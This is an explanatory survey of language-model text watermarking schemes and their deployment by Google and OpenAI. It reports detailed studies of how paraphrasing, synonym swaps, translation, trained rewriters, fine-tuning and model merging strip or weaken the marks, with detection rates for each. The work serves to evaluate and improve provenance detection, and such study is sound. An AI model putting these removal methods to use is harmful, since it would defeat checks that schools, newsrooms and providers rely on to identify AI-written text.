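The second result is hard to reconcile with how SynthID-Text works. Given its four-token window, changing 70% of tokens at random would leave only about 0.2% of them with their original scores, far too few to detect the watermark. The program probably changed much less than 70%. It could replace only words that have synonyms, and it filled each gap with the word that a second model rated most likely, which may often have been the original. The test is good evidence that SynthID-Text survives light editing, but weak evidence that it survives when most words are replaced.

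In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) found much more damage when they replaced up to 30% of words. The average g-value of SynthID-Text passages fell from 0.563 to 0.510, while unmarked text averaged 0.501. About 15% of the surplus over unmarked text remained, close to the 17% that the four-token window predicts for random changes. The average number of grammatical errors rose from about 2 to 24 per text. OpenAI's editing test also suggests that changing words seriously damages a watermark.

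Green-list watermarks with short windows survive word substitution better. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces and tests a green-list scheme designed to let an organisation check a text without showing it to the provider. After synonyms replaced 30% of the eligible words, the detector still caught more than 85% of texts marked with a two-token window, at a nominal 1% false positive rate and given enough tokens. More of the signal survived with a one-token window, and less with a four-token window.

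### Pasting and translating

Pasting marked text into a longer document leaves the marked words unchanged, but it can hide the mark from a detector that scores the whole document. Han and colleagues placed each 200-token passage in human-written text ten times as long. The surplus of favoured tokens stays the same but is spread over eleven times as many tokens, which divides the z-score by √11, or about 3.3. The detector flagged 99.5% of these mixtures, but also 53% of the unmarked texts, so a flag was weak evidence of a watermark.

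The 2023 reliability study addressed this problem with a detector that scores many stretches of the document and reports the highest score. This recovers the marked passage's original score. Checking many stretches makes a high score by chance more likely, so the threshold has to rise, but a long marked passage can usually clear it.

Back-translation, or translating a text into another language and back, is more damaging because the second translation generates every word anew. Han and colleagues tested it with a small translation model of 600 million parameters. After translation through Japanese, the detector caught 71.5% of marked texts and wrongly flagged 3% of human ones. After Chinese, it caught 67.5% and wrongly flagged 22.5%. It still flagged marked texts three times as often as human ones, so the researchers overstate the damage when they call the Chinese result only slightly better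 than random guessing. But the detector would be useless to a school, because it would wrongly flag more than a fifth of the students who wrote their own essays.

The quality of the translator mattered more than the language. Han and colleagues also translated text from an improved scheme, SynGuard, into Chinese and back. The detection rate was 68% with a small translation model and 92% with Google Translate, at false positive rates of 7% and 5.8%. A good translator probably returns wording closer to the original, and so keeps more of the mark. The researchers didn't score the translations for quality, so the small model may have removed some of the mark by making the text worse.

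Ng and colleagues, who did check quality, found that translating text into German, French or Spanish and back left 40% to 47% of the SynthID-Text surplus and lowered a standard measure of similarity in meaning by about 6%. Translation weakened the watermark less than their synonym swaps did, and it also did less harm to the quality of the text.

### Paraphrasing by another model

The gentlest paraphrasing tests use DIPPER with its controls near the bottom of their range. At the strongest of these mild settings, Han and colleagues report an F1 of 0.84 for SynthID-Text, which corresponds to catching 89.5% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 23% of human ones. With equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67.

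*Vaporizer*, by contrast, makes the attacks look weaker than they were. Ng and colleagues tested three schemes on 100 writing prompts and counted a SynthID-Text mark as removed only when the average g-value fell below 0.5. About half of all unmarked texts score above 0.5, so even an attack that completely erased the mark would be counted as successful only about half the time. By this count, the most successful attack, a paraphrasing model called Pegasus, had a 14% success rate, and synonym swaps had an 11% rate.

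The published averages and spreads allow a rough estimate of how many texts the detector would catch at a fixed false positive rate, which is a more useful measure. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 1% false positive rate for SynthID-Text needs a threshold of about 0.522. The detector would then catch about 9% of texts after the synonym swaps and about two-thirds after Pegasus. This reverses the ranking of the two attacks and makes the synonym attack look far more effective than its 11% suggests.

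A second scheme, Unigram, keeps one green list throughout the text, so edits to neighbouring words do no extra harm. Ng and colleagues call it the most resistant of the three, with Pegasus removing the mark from 23% of texts. By the same conversion, though, the detector would miss roughly 94% of those texts at a 1% false positive rate. The third scheme hides a digital signature that anyone can verify, and every attack, including swapping neighbouring words, broke it every time.

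Two 2026 studies used general-purpose language models as rewriters and fixed the false positive rate in advance. Luan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrase watermarked answers to everyday questions. At a nominal 1% false positive rate, the detector for their own scheme caught fewer than 10% of the paraphrases from either model for every window tested, and none of the schemes they tested remained reliable. The standard green-list schemes also did worse against GPT-3.5 than the 2023 reliability study found, but the two studies used different generation and attack settings, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

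te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, found that more of the mark survived. Their subject was a weight watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many internal sub-networks, called experts. The researchers trained a preference for green tokens into three of these experts. They then had a 7-billion-parameter model from another developer paraphrase 300-token passages. At a 1% false positive rate, detection fell from 95.3% to 34.9% on OLMoE, an open research model, and from 91.6% to 57.0% on a DeepSeek model.

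This test has two controls that most others lack. The researchers paraphrased unmarked text in the same way, and the detector flagged at most 1.1% of it, so paraphrasing didn't create false alarms. They also checked that the paraphrases kept their meaning. On a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts 1, a paraphrase and its original averaged 0.63, while two separate answers to the same prompt averaged 0.13. The gap between the two models is large even though the rewriter, length and false positive rate were the same, so a result for one marked model may not apply to another.

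All these rewriters were general tools. Other researchers train a rewriter specifically to defeat watermarks, rewarding it when its output reads well and escapes a known scheme's detector. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, found that such rewriters evaded every scheme tested, and that training against one scheme also worked against schemes the rewriter had not seen. Since the training doesn't require the provider's key, keeping the key secret offers little protection. Detection rates from tests with ordinary paraphrasers are therefore best read as optimistic estimates of how well a watermark would survive a prepared attacker. They are still relevant to cases such as a student asking a chatbot to reword an essay.

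### Marks in the meaning

Paraphrasing changes words but aims to keep the meaning, so several groups have put the watermark in the meaning instead. SemStamp, which Hou and colleagues introduced in 2023, marks whole sentences. A separate model converts each sentence into an embedding, a point in a space where sentences with similar meanings are close together. The key and the previous sentence determine which regions of this space are allowed, and the language model writes candidate sentences until one lands in an allowed region. Rewording a sentence moves its embedding only a short distance, so it usually stays in the same region.

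*AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared SemStamp with token-level schemes on 12-sentence passages from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. After Pegasus rewrote web text one sentence at a time, the SemStamp detector caught 47.1% of passages at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 1% for the ordinary green-list detector.

SemStamp does much worse when the rewriter merges or splits sentences. If one sentence becomes two, the detector uses the wrong preceding sentence to derive the next sentence's regions, so it loses the next sentence's evidence as well. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed the number of sentences in most of the 500 passages they checked. In a separate test, deleting a fifth of the sentences at random cut SemStamp's detection rate to around 50%, even at a 5% false positive rate.

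AliMark, their own scheme, removes the dependence on neighbouring sentences. The key includes a long secret string of bits, and each sentence is meant to carry the next eight. Each bit records which side of a secret dividing plane the sentence's embedding falls on. For every sentence, the model writes 64 candidates and the software keeps the one whose bits match best. A random sentence has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight bits, so 64 independent candidates would include a perfect match about 22% of the time. The software usually has to accept a partial match.

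The AliMark detector reads the bits of each sentence and lines them up with the secret string, allowing for missing or extra sentences. It also tries merging each pair of neighbouring sentences and splitting each sentence in half, in case the rewriter split or merged sentences. After GPT-3.5 rewrote whole texts, AliMark caught 36% of web passages and 60.2% of passages based on book text at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 3.4% and 0% for SynthID-Text.

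The biggest drawback is that the model has to write many sentences for each one it keeps. The software can share some of the work between candidate sentences, but using fewer of them to save computing weakens the watermark. On the book passages, with a 5% false positive rate, detection after GPT-3.5 rewriting fell from 66.6% with 64 candidates to 29.6% with eight.

Sentence marks also provide fewer pieces of evidence than token marks. When Li and colleagues shortened the book passages to four sentences, the detection rate after the same rewriting was 29.2%. Letting the detector try one merge and one split together raised the number of versions it tried from 24 to 144 but slightly lowered detection, probably because unmarked text also had more chances to match the secret string.

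*POSTMARK* (Chang, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark that doesn't need access to the model that wrote the text. The software computes an embedding of the finished text and uses a secret table to choose words related to its topic. A second language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, then rewrites the text to include them. A paraphrase should have nearly the same embedding as the original, so the detector can rebuild almost the same word list and count how many of the words, or close synonyms, appear. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 59.4% to 65% of GPT-4 passages after GPT-3.5 paraphrased them.

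PostMark is easier to detect after paraphrasing when it adds more words. When the additions equaled 6% of the text's length, detection after paraphrasing was 20.8%, and a GPT-4 judge rated the marked version at least as good as the original in 84% of comparisons. At 30%, detection rose to 98%, but the judge rated the marked version at least as good in 55% of comparisons. Some additions were harmless rewording, but others were new claims. In one example, the model added a sentence, with no basis in the original, praising an officer's attention to detail. In generated biographies, PostMark also lowered the share of statements supported by Wikipedia from 40.2% to 37.3%, though green lists lowered it by about as much.

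Price is another obstacle. Chang and colleagues estimate that marking 100 tokens with the commercial models they used costs about $1.20, or $12 for a 1,000-token essay. They expect open models to cost less, and an open version detected 52.1% of paraphrased passages, compared with 59.4% for the commercial one.

SynGuard, the proposed repair for SynthID-Text, combines the two approaches. It keeps the usual tournament signal and also uses an earlier method, SIR, to favour tokens according to the meaning of the text so far. After the mild DIPPER paraphrase, SynGuard kept the detection rate at 90% and cut the false positive rate from 23% to 5%. Marking took about twice as long as with SynthID-Text alone. SynGuard also loses the distortion-free property of Google's version, because it adds a preference to the model's probabilities.

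There is little evidence that SynGuard survives heavy rewriting. Han and colleagues offer a proof that the mark survives any change that preserves meaning, but the proof assumes that the scheme will still favour the reworded tokens, which is the main thing a test needs to establish. SIR, which supplies most of SynGuard's signal, did poorly on its own in tests by Li and colleagues. On web text rewritten by GPT-3.5, its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was zero with one small model and 10.6% with another.

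### The results on a common footing

The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, before and after the attack. The *Vaporizer* rows are estimates from the published averages and spreads, as above. The table omits the results from Han and colleagues because each has its own false positive rate and can't be converted to 1%.

| Scheme | Test and text | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
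| Green list | Li and colleagues, 12 sentences | GPT-3.5, whole text | 100% | 0.2% |
| SynthID-Text | Li and colleagues, 12 sentences | GPT-3.5, whole text | 100% | 3.4% |
| SemStamp | Li and colleagues, 12 sentences | GPT-3.5, whole text | 84.2% | 12.7% |
| AliMark | Li and colleagues, 12 sentences | GPT-3.5, whole text | 99.2% | 36.0% |
| Green list | Chang and colleagues, continuations of encyclopedia text | GPT-3.5, sentence by sentence | 98.2% | 21.6% |
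| PostMark | Chang and colleagues, continuations of encyclopedia text | GPT-3.5, sentence by sentence | 99.4% | 46.4% |
| Weight watermark, OLMoE | te Lintelo and colleagues, 300 tokens | 7-billion-parameter model | 95.3% | 34.9% |
| Weight watermark, DeepSeek | te Lintelo and colleagues, 300 tokens | 7-billion-parameter model | 91.6% | 57.0% |
| SynthID-Text | Ng and colleagues, 100 writing prompts | Synonym swaps | about 99% | about 9% |
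| SynthID-Text | Ng and colleagues, 100 writing prompts | Translation through German | about 99% | about 62% |

The two green-list results differ by a factor of about 100 at the same false positive rate, even though both tests used GPT-3.5 as the rewriter. Li and colleagues let it reword heavily and rearrange sentences, and they ran each scheme with its default settings. Chang and colleagues had it rewrite one sentence at a time, and they had tuned each scheme to resist paraphrasing. Results with DIPPER also differ. SynthID-Text seemed fairly robust when Han and colleagues used mild settings, but detection on web text fell to 5.8% when Li and colleagues turned up DIPPER's vocabulary control.

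Detection after paraphrasing also depends on the model that wrote the text. Chang and colleagues watermarked text from two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model. The green-list detector identified 74.8% of paraphrased passages from the raw version, but only 21.6% from the version trained to follow instructions. Average entropy per token was 3.6 bits for the raw version and 1.6 bits for the instruction-trained one, so the instruction-trained version left much less room for a watermark. People mostly use instruction-trained models, so results from raw models probably overstate how well the watermark survives paraphrasing.

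The choice of threshold can change detection results even for unedited text. In tests by Li and colleagues, a refined version of SemStamp caught 91.1% of unaltered web passages at a 5% false positive rate, but 23.3% at 1%. Papers that report only results at the 5% rate, or a score averaged over all thresholds, can make a scheme look ready for use when it would falsely accuse too many people.

A test that ignores text quality can exaggerate the threat from an attack or the merit of a watermark. Many users wouldn't accept a text in which an attack removed the mark but left 24 grammatical errors. A scheme can also gain robustness by making the prose worse. Unigram caught 93.4% of paraphrased passages from the raw Llama model, the best result for any scheme on that model. But the judge rated the marked text at least as good as unmarked text in only 17% of comparisons, and Chang and colleagues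 found that it was often repetitive.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these studies marked text from models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots. The rewriters were usually old models such as GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. A newer rewriter can change more wording without spoiling the text, which favours the attacker. On the other hand, none of the tests used a rewriter with its own watermark, so a paraphrase that picked up a second provider's mark would have counted as a successful escape.

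The tests use people mainly to judge quality. The exception is the 2023 reliability study, which asked people to reword text thoroughly. An ordinary writer who fixes two sentences, deletes a paragraph and adds an introduction would probably leave more of the watermark than a machine that rewrites every line.

The biggest gap in the laboratory tests is that they don't measure how often people reword AI text. Suppose a detector catches 99% of unchanged texts and 5% of rewritten ones. If one user in ten rewrites, it catches about 90% of all texts that started out watermarked. If six in ten do, it catches about 43%. Estimating the share of users who rewrite requires evidence about how people use rewriting tools, and that share could easily matter more than the choice of watermark.

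## Experiments on building a watermark into open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model chooses its sampler, so they can leave out a sampling watermark without rewording the text or reducing its quality. The developer controls only the probabilities that the weights produce. This rules out the Gumbel-max method, because the user supplies the random numbers that would carry the signal.

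A weight watermark has to make some tokens more likely, which usually lowers the quality of the text. Researchers mostly measure this loss by perplexity, which is how unlikely the text is under another language model. Lower perplexity generally means more natural text.

Forgery matters less for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Anyone can run the marked model and produce marked text on any subject, so a match shows only that the text came from that model or one of its descendants.

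### Training a model to imitate marked text

Gu, Li and colleagues describe one way to build a watermark into the weights in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024). They give a teacher model an ordinary sampling watermark and train a copy, the student, to imitate the teacher. In one version, the student trains on text written by the teacher. In the other, it learns to match the teacher's probabilities, with the green tokens already boosted, at every position in a large body of text. After training, ordinary sampling from the student produces a surplus of green tokens that the original detector can find.

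The student doesn't learn the rule perfectly. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model this way with a one-token window and a weak bonus (δ = 1). The detector's AUROC was 0.99 on the teacher's text and 0.84 on the student's. Doubling the bonus raised the AUROC on the student's text to 0.99, but the student's perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.0, compared with 3.6 for the unmarked model.

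Longer windows are much harder to learn. With a two-token window, even the stronger bonus gave an AUROC of only 0.54, barely above chance. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the student must learn 50,000 green lists for a one-token window and 2.5 billion for a two-token window. This kind of training is therefore very unlikely to reproduce a scheme like SynthID-Text, which uses a four-token window, well enough to watermark single essays.

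### Adding secret noise to the weights

Other designs edit the weights directly, without training. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues) adds a secret random number to each token's bias, a constant that the last layer adds to that token's logit in every context. Tokens with a positive number then appear slightly more often, and tokens with a negative number slightly less often. The detector adds up the secret numbers of the distinct tokens in a text. The total should be close to zero for unrelated text and grows with length for marked text. The method resembles a fixed green list, except that every token has its own bonus or penalty.

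Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin put the noise somewhere less conspicuous. In *GaussMark* (2025) they add it to weights that the model already has, such as one matrix in one layer, relying on evidence that language models tolerate small changes to their weights. The noise no longer favours the same tokens everywhere, so the detector can't simply count. It computes the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the text more likely, and checks whether the secret noise points the same way:

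$$Z = \frac{\varepsilon \cdot \nabla \log p(x)}{\sigma\,\lVert \nabla \log p(x) \rVert}$$

Here ε is the secret noise, σ is its standard deviation, $p(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the text, and ∇ is the gradient, which is the direction of steepest increase. If the noisy model wrote the text, moving the weights towards the noise should make the text more likely, and $Z$ should be positive. If the text has nothing to do with the noise, $Z$ follows a standard bell curve whatever the style or subject. The false positive rate can therefore be calculated, as it can for a sampling watermark. The checker has to run the model forwards and partly backwards on every text, which is much slower than counting green tokens.

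### OpenMark and OpenStamp

Xue and colleagues try to fix the imperfect learning with a scheme called OpenMark. They train the watermark rule and the student together, rather than making the student learn a fixed rule. A small network reads the previous ten words and gives every token in the vocabulary a bonus or a penalty. The student learns to follow these adjustments, while the network shifts towards adjustments the student can learn. The easiest pattern to learn would be no bonuses, so the training also discourages bonuses from shrinking towards zero. The owner keeps the network secret and uses it as the key.

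OpenMark also tries to prevent later training from erasing the mark. The researchers fine-tuned a marked model by training it further on new text. Marked text preserved the signal, but ordinary text erased it, and so did text generated with the bonuses reversed. Ordinary text has no preference for the favoured tokens, so training on it weakens the model's preference for them, and someone unaware of the watermark can remove it by accident. During training, OpenMark therefore estimates which small change to the weights would best teach the model the reversed pattern, and adjusts the student so that such a change has little effect.

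*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the last layer, the matrix that turns the model's internal state into logits, by adding a fixed matrix to it. The added matrix converts the internal state into a representation of meaning, uses that to choose among 254 green lists, and adds a bonus to the tokens on the chosen lists. Because the choice depends on meaning and not on the exact preceding words, rewording disturbs it less. The detector still caught 91% of passages from a watermarked Llama 2 model after another model had paraphrased them.

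The OpenStamp detector compares the probability of a text under the marked model with its probability under the unmarked original, which the developer keeps private:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

This uses more of the signal than counting does. On 200-token texts from two 7-billion-parameter models, the detection rate was close to 100% even at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Python code usually has little entropy, but it was still detectable 92% of the time for one model and 84% for the other, compared with 13% and 20% for a model trained to imitate a green list.

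OpenStamp has no formula for its false positive rate. Unmarked text scores differently depending on who or what wrote it, so the owner has to set the threshold by testing samples. This removes much of a watermark's safety advantage over a style classifier. OpenMark has the same weakness, although its threshold held up well in testing. When set for a 1% false positive rate, it wrongly flagged 1.06% of new human-written texts and 0.82% of texts from an unrelated model.

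### What happens when people modify the model

People who download a model often change it before using it. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) count almost 200,000 modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and define durability as a watermark's ability to survive such changes. They tested four common kinds: quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits; pruning, which sets many of them to zero; merging, which averages the weights of two models; and fine-tuning, which continues the training.

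Researchers watermarked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with each method, modified it, and generated 100 news passages of 200 tokens each time. The table shows the share of passages the detector caught at a 5% false positive rate.

| Change to the model | Trained to imitate a green list | GaussMark | Noise in the last layer's biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 99% | 96% | 99% |
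| Pruning half of the weights | 100% | 94% | not tested |
| Merging equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |

With 100 passages per cell, differences of about ten points may be chance, but the overall pattern is clear. Quantization and pruning, which are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, also preserve the mark. Fine-tuning on web text destroys most of it within 500 steps. The researchers concluded that none of the methods was durable. They measured detection at a 5% false positive rate, and it would be lower at the stricter rate a school or newsroom would need.

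LoRA, a very popular form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, trains small add-on matrices and does less damage to the watermark. After 2,500 LoRA steps on maths problems, the model trained to imitate a green list still had a detection rate of 99% on news text, but detection was much lower on maths text. The watermark fades fastest in the subject the user trained the model on, which is probably also the subject they will use it to write about.

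More training on marked text helps the watermark survive later training. On GPT-2, a small and old model, the same researchers compared the usual 40 million tokens of imitation training with about 9 billion. After 2,500 further steps on web text, detection at a 1% false positive rate was 47% with the short training and 63% with the long one. Training GPT-2 from scratch on marked text gave 57% after the web text. After further training on maths, it gave 91%, compared with 48% for the short imitation training. The extra training would be expensive for a large model, and more than a third of passages still went undetected after the web text.

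Xue and colleagues ran similar tests on their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a stricter 1% false positive rate. Before any modification, OpenMark's detector caught 92% of 200-token texts, and the older methods caught at most 84%. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on maths, OpenMark caught 43% and the older methods at most 22%. After 1,500 steps, OpenMark caught 17% and the older methods at most 8%. On a programming dataset, OpenMark's lead over the older methods was only two percentage points after 300 steps and five after 1,500.

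The mark can still be present when the detection rate is 17%. If the scores follow a bell curve and the mark weakens evenly across texts, the detector would need about 1,400 tokens instead of 200 to catch 90% of them. A detector that needs 1,400 tokens might identify a network of spam accounts, but not a student essay of ordinary length.

Merging is a separate problem because it takes almost no compute and lets people combine the skills of several models. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. At each training step, they mix the student's weights with those of the unwatermarked original in a random proportion, and train the student so that the mixture is watermarked. With one common merging method, this raised detection at a 1% false positive rate by an average of 25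 percentage points over ordinary imitation training.

Merging two fine-tuned versions of the marked model restored some of the signal that fine-tuning had removed, probably because averaging them recovers part of what both inherited from the marked model. The improvement started from a low level, since fine-tuning had cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the new training and 28–40% on other subjects.

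### How OpenStamp holds up

Bakshi and colleagues simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the marked model on web text to erase the mark. They fine-tuned with LoRA for up to 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens. Detection declined for every method they tested, but OpenStamp remained easier to detect than the older methods.

In an outside test, *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) put OpenStamp into a Llama 2 and a Mistral model and fine-tuned them with LoRA on web text for 500 steps. The detector then caught 28.8% of the Llama texts and 11.6% of the Mistral texts. Quantization and pruning left detection between 85.6% and 94.8%. The detector flagged none of 500 unmarked texts per model, so the threshold was fairly strict. Each text was only 64 tokens long. A text of 200 tokens, the length OpenStamp's designers used, would score about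 1.8 times as high relative to chance, so these results probably understate how well OpenStamp does at that length.

Shekhar and colleagues also explain why fine-tuning weakens the watermark much more than compression does. For small changes to the logits, the average evidence per token shifts by the covariance between those changes and the watermark's bonuses. Rounding errors from quantization have little to do with the bonuses, so they mostly cancel out. Fine-tuning on unmarked text lowers the same tokens that the watermark raised, so the losses add up. The predicted average loss matched what they measured after fine-tuning. They also derived an upper limit on the share of marked texts a detector could miss, but it was uninformative because it came out at 100% in all eight test cases.

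Instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, is a more typical use. Bakshi and colleagues trained their watermarked models for one pass through a set of instructions and measured detection at a 1% false positive rate. OpenStamp's detection rate stayed at nearly 100% for both models on news text, but on answers to instructions it fell to 70% for Llama 2 and 45% for Mistral. On the same answers, noise in the biases reached 71% and 59%. GaussMark reached 30% on the Llama model and imitation training 9%.

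This test favours OpenStamp, because the researchers fine-tuned only the inner layers and left the last one, which holds the mark, untouched. Many people fine-tune this way, so the result is relevant to ordinary users, but it is less relevant to someone trying to remove the mark. Bakshi and colleagues also tried replacing the last layer with random values and retraining it. The model was still useless after 800 million tokens, with a perplexity of 352 compared with 15 before. But an attacker doesn't need to start from random values, because ordinary fine-tuning weakens the mark and keeps the model fluent.

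### The proof that a mark can't be removed

Christ and colleagues prove that the noise they add to the biases is unremovable under certain assumptions. For a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, secret noise with standard deviation ε shifts the biases by a distance of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ in a random direction. To remove the mark, an attacker has to reverse this shift.

An attacker who doesn't know the direction has to guess. In $n$ dimensions, a random step of length $L$ moves only about $L/\sqrt{n}$ along any particular direction. To move $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ in the right direction, the attacker therefore needs a random step of about $\varepsilon n$. That is $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the step that added the mark, or more than 200 times as long for a vocabulary of 50,000. A step that long would remove the mark but ruin the model. The formal result is slightly weaker, by a factor that grows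 very slowly with $n$.

The proof assumes that, after seeing the marked biases, the attacker's beliefs about each original bias follow a bell curve centred on the marked value, so the original seems equally likely to be higher or lower. For detection from text, the proof also assumes that the attacker changes only the biases in the last layer and that the text has enough entropy. The researchers argue that other changes wouldn't help the attacker much, but leave the proof to future work.

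They tested the idea on two models from Meta's OPT family, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The main attack added more random noise to the biases of the larger model. When this noise was as strong as the watermark, detection stayed above 80% for the stronger watermark settings. With twice as much noise, the strongest watermark was still detectable at least half the time, but a judging model scored the text's quality at 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text. The other attack replaced random tokens in the output and did moderate damage.

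An ignorant attacker would add random noise, so these tests confirm the theorem but don't test its assumption that the attacker is ignorant. The guarantee is also loose for texts of ordinary length. Even at a mild setting of ε = 0.3, the detector could still miss about 36% of texts with 125 distinct tokens under the bound, and most passages in the experiments had fewer than 100.

The assumption fails in practice in at least two ways. Gloaguen and colleagues note that no prominent open model has biases in its last layer, so the developer has to add them. An attacker then knows that every original bias was zero and can delete the new ones. The attacker can also learn what good text looks like, because every step of fine-tuning on ordinary web text gives information about which tokens the marked model uses too often. In the tests above, 500 steps of full fine-tuning cut detection of this mark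 from 98% to 24%.

Christ and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could stop an attacker who knows enough to train a good model from scratch. But an attacker doesn't need to train anything if someone else has already published a strong unmarked model, which provides a free and unlimited supply of good text. The bar is therefore lower than it may have seemed in 2024. The assumption that attackers lack this knowledge is most plausible when the marked model is clearly better than every unmarked one, in a field where good text is hard to find.

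### Marks that pass from one model to another

Some open models might carry traces of a watermark that their developers didn't choose to add. Developers often train models on the output of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. If the stronger model's text is watermarked, the student model may pick up some of the watermark's preference for certain tokens, an effect that Gu, Li and colleagues produced deliberately. In 2024 a team at Meta called watermarked text "radioactive" because training on it leaves a trace in the new model.

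Sander and colleagues tested this with current schemes in the TextSeal paper. A 14-billion-parameter teacher model solved maths problems while Gumbel-max, TextSeal or SynthID-Text watermarked its output, each using a three-token window. For each scheme, the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter student on about 2,000 to 2,400 correct solutions. The student's score on a standard maths test rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, about the same as with unmarked solutions.

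To look for the trace, the researchers fed the training solutions back to the student, recorded its most likely token at each position, and used the key to check whether these predictions leaned towards the favoured tokens. All three marks had passed to the student. For TextSeal, the chance of such a strong result without any inheritance was about 1 in 10⁸⁴, even before they gave more weight to high-entropy tokens.

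That number corresponds to a surplus of about 19 standard deviations, which is so large because the test scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens. The preference at each token is tiny. Since the z-score grows with the square root of the number of tokens, a 200-token sample with the same signal would have a z-score of about 0.2, and a detector set to a 1% false positive rate would flag fewer than 2% of such samples. To catch half of them, the detector would need 20,000 to 30,000 tokens in each sample. Even this estimate is optimistic for ordinary writing, because the test used the texts the student had trained on.

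Inheritance can therefore help a provider show that a particular model was trained on its output, if the provider has the student model and a good idea of which texts the developer used. A schoolteacher can't use it to tell whether the student model wrote an essay. The same weakness also has a benefit, since text from the student model is unlikely to trigger the provider's detector and be attributed to the wrong model.

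Inherited marks may become more common, because developers who train on text from Gemini, Claude or OpenAI's models may now be training on marked data. But a real training set mixes text from many models and people, with several keys or none, and each source dilutes the others. A developer who doesn't want the mark could also fine-tune the student model on unmarked text afterwards. Individual essays would carry an inherited mark only if most of the training text had the same easily learned mark, and the marks that providers use have windows too long to be learned easily.

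### Models that are already public

For every deliberate design here, the developer has to build the watermark into the weights before publishing them. Bakshi and colleagues state this limit for OpenStamp, which depends on the unmarked original staying private. If the original is public, anyone can subtract it from the marked version to recover the watermark, or use the original instead.

The researchers watermarked Llama, Mistral and other models whose unmarked weights are already public, and the OpenStamp team released watermarked versions of four popular models. These tests show how a watermark might behave in a future model, but developers can't recall the unmarked weights that people have already copied. Those copies will keep producing unmarked text for as long as anyone runs them. A watermark in a new open model can only affect people who choose that model over the older, unmarked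 ones.

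## What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have deployed and measured

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all use sampling watermarks, which they apply on their own servers before a customer sees the answer. They differ in where they turn the watermark on, how much testing they have published and who they allow to check text for it.

### Google's test on live traffic

Google had built SynthID-Text into the Gemini app and website by October 2024, when Dathathri and colleagues published the method. Google also released the code as open source, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open-sources AI text watermarking for Gemini*, so any developer can run the same tournament sampling with their own key.

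Google DeepMind told the outlet that the method works on as few as three sentences and gets more reliable with length. Whether three sentences are enough depends on the model. Three sentences are perhaps 75 tokens, and with 30 rounds the average g-value of an unmarked text that short has a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The marked passages that Ng and colleagues tested averaged 0.563, which at that length is six standard deviations above chance. If a model with less choice between words produced only a quarter of that surplus, its passages would average 1.5 standard deviations above chance, and a detector set to a 1% false positive rate would miss about four in five of them.

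Google's largest published test measured how watermarking affects answer quality and did not measure detection. The company sent part of Gemini's real traffic to a watermarked model and compared how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Across nearly 20 million responses, the ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers showed no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people compared the two kinds of answers side by side and saw no difference in quality.

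A test of that size should detect small losses. Suppose half the responses came from each version and one in a thousand received a thumbs-down. Each version would receive about 10,000 thumbs-downs, and the two totals would differ by about 140 by chance alone. A 4% rise, or 400 extra thumbs-downs, would be easy to distinguish from chance. The test can't show whether Gemini's answers to the same prompt became more alike, because each user rated one answer at a time.

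Dathathri and colleagues measured detection separately, on open models much smaller than Gemini. They acknowledge that editing the text, including paraphrasing it with another model, weakens the mark, and that the mark is weaker where the model has little choice of words. The 20 million responses do not show how often Google's detector would find the mark in a Gemini answer that someone has revised.

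### Why OpenAI held back in 2024

OpenAI had a working text watermark by 2024 and didn't release it. The company explained why in a 4 August update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), but didn't mention a commercial worry about losing users.

The technical reason was that the mark survived some changes but not others. OpenAI called it "highly accurate" and effective against "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing", but weaker when someone translated the text or had another generative model reword it. Determined users could easily get round it. By paraphrasing, OpenAI evidently meant changing a phrase here and there, since it said the mark was weaker when a model reworded the whole text. This is consistent with the laboratory results. OpenAI published no rates, so the accuracy of the 2024 version can't be checked.

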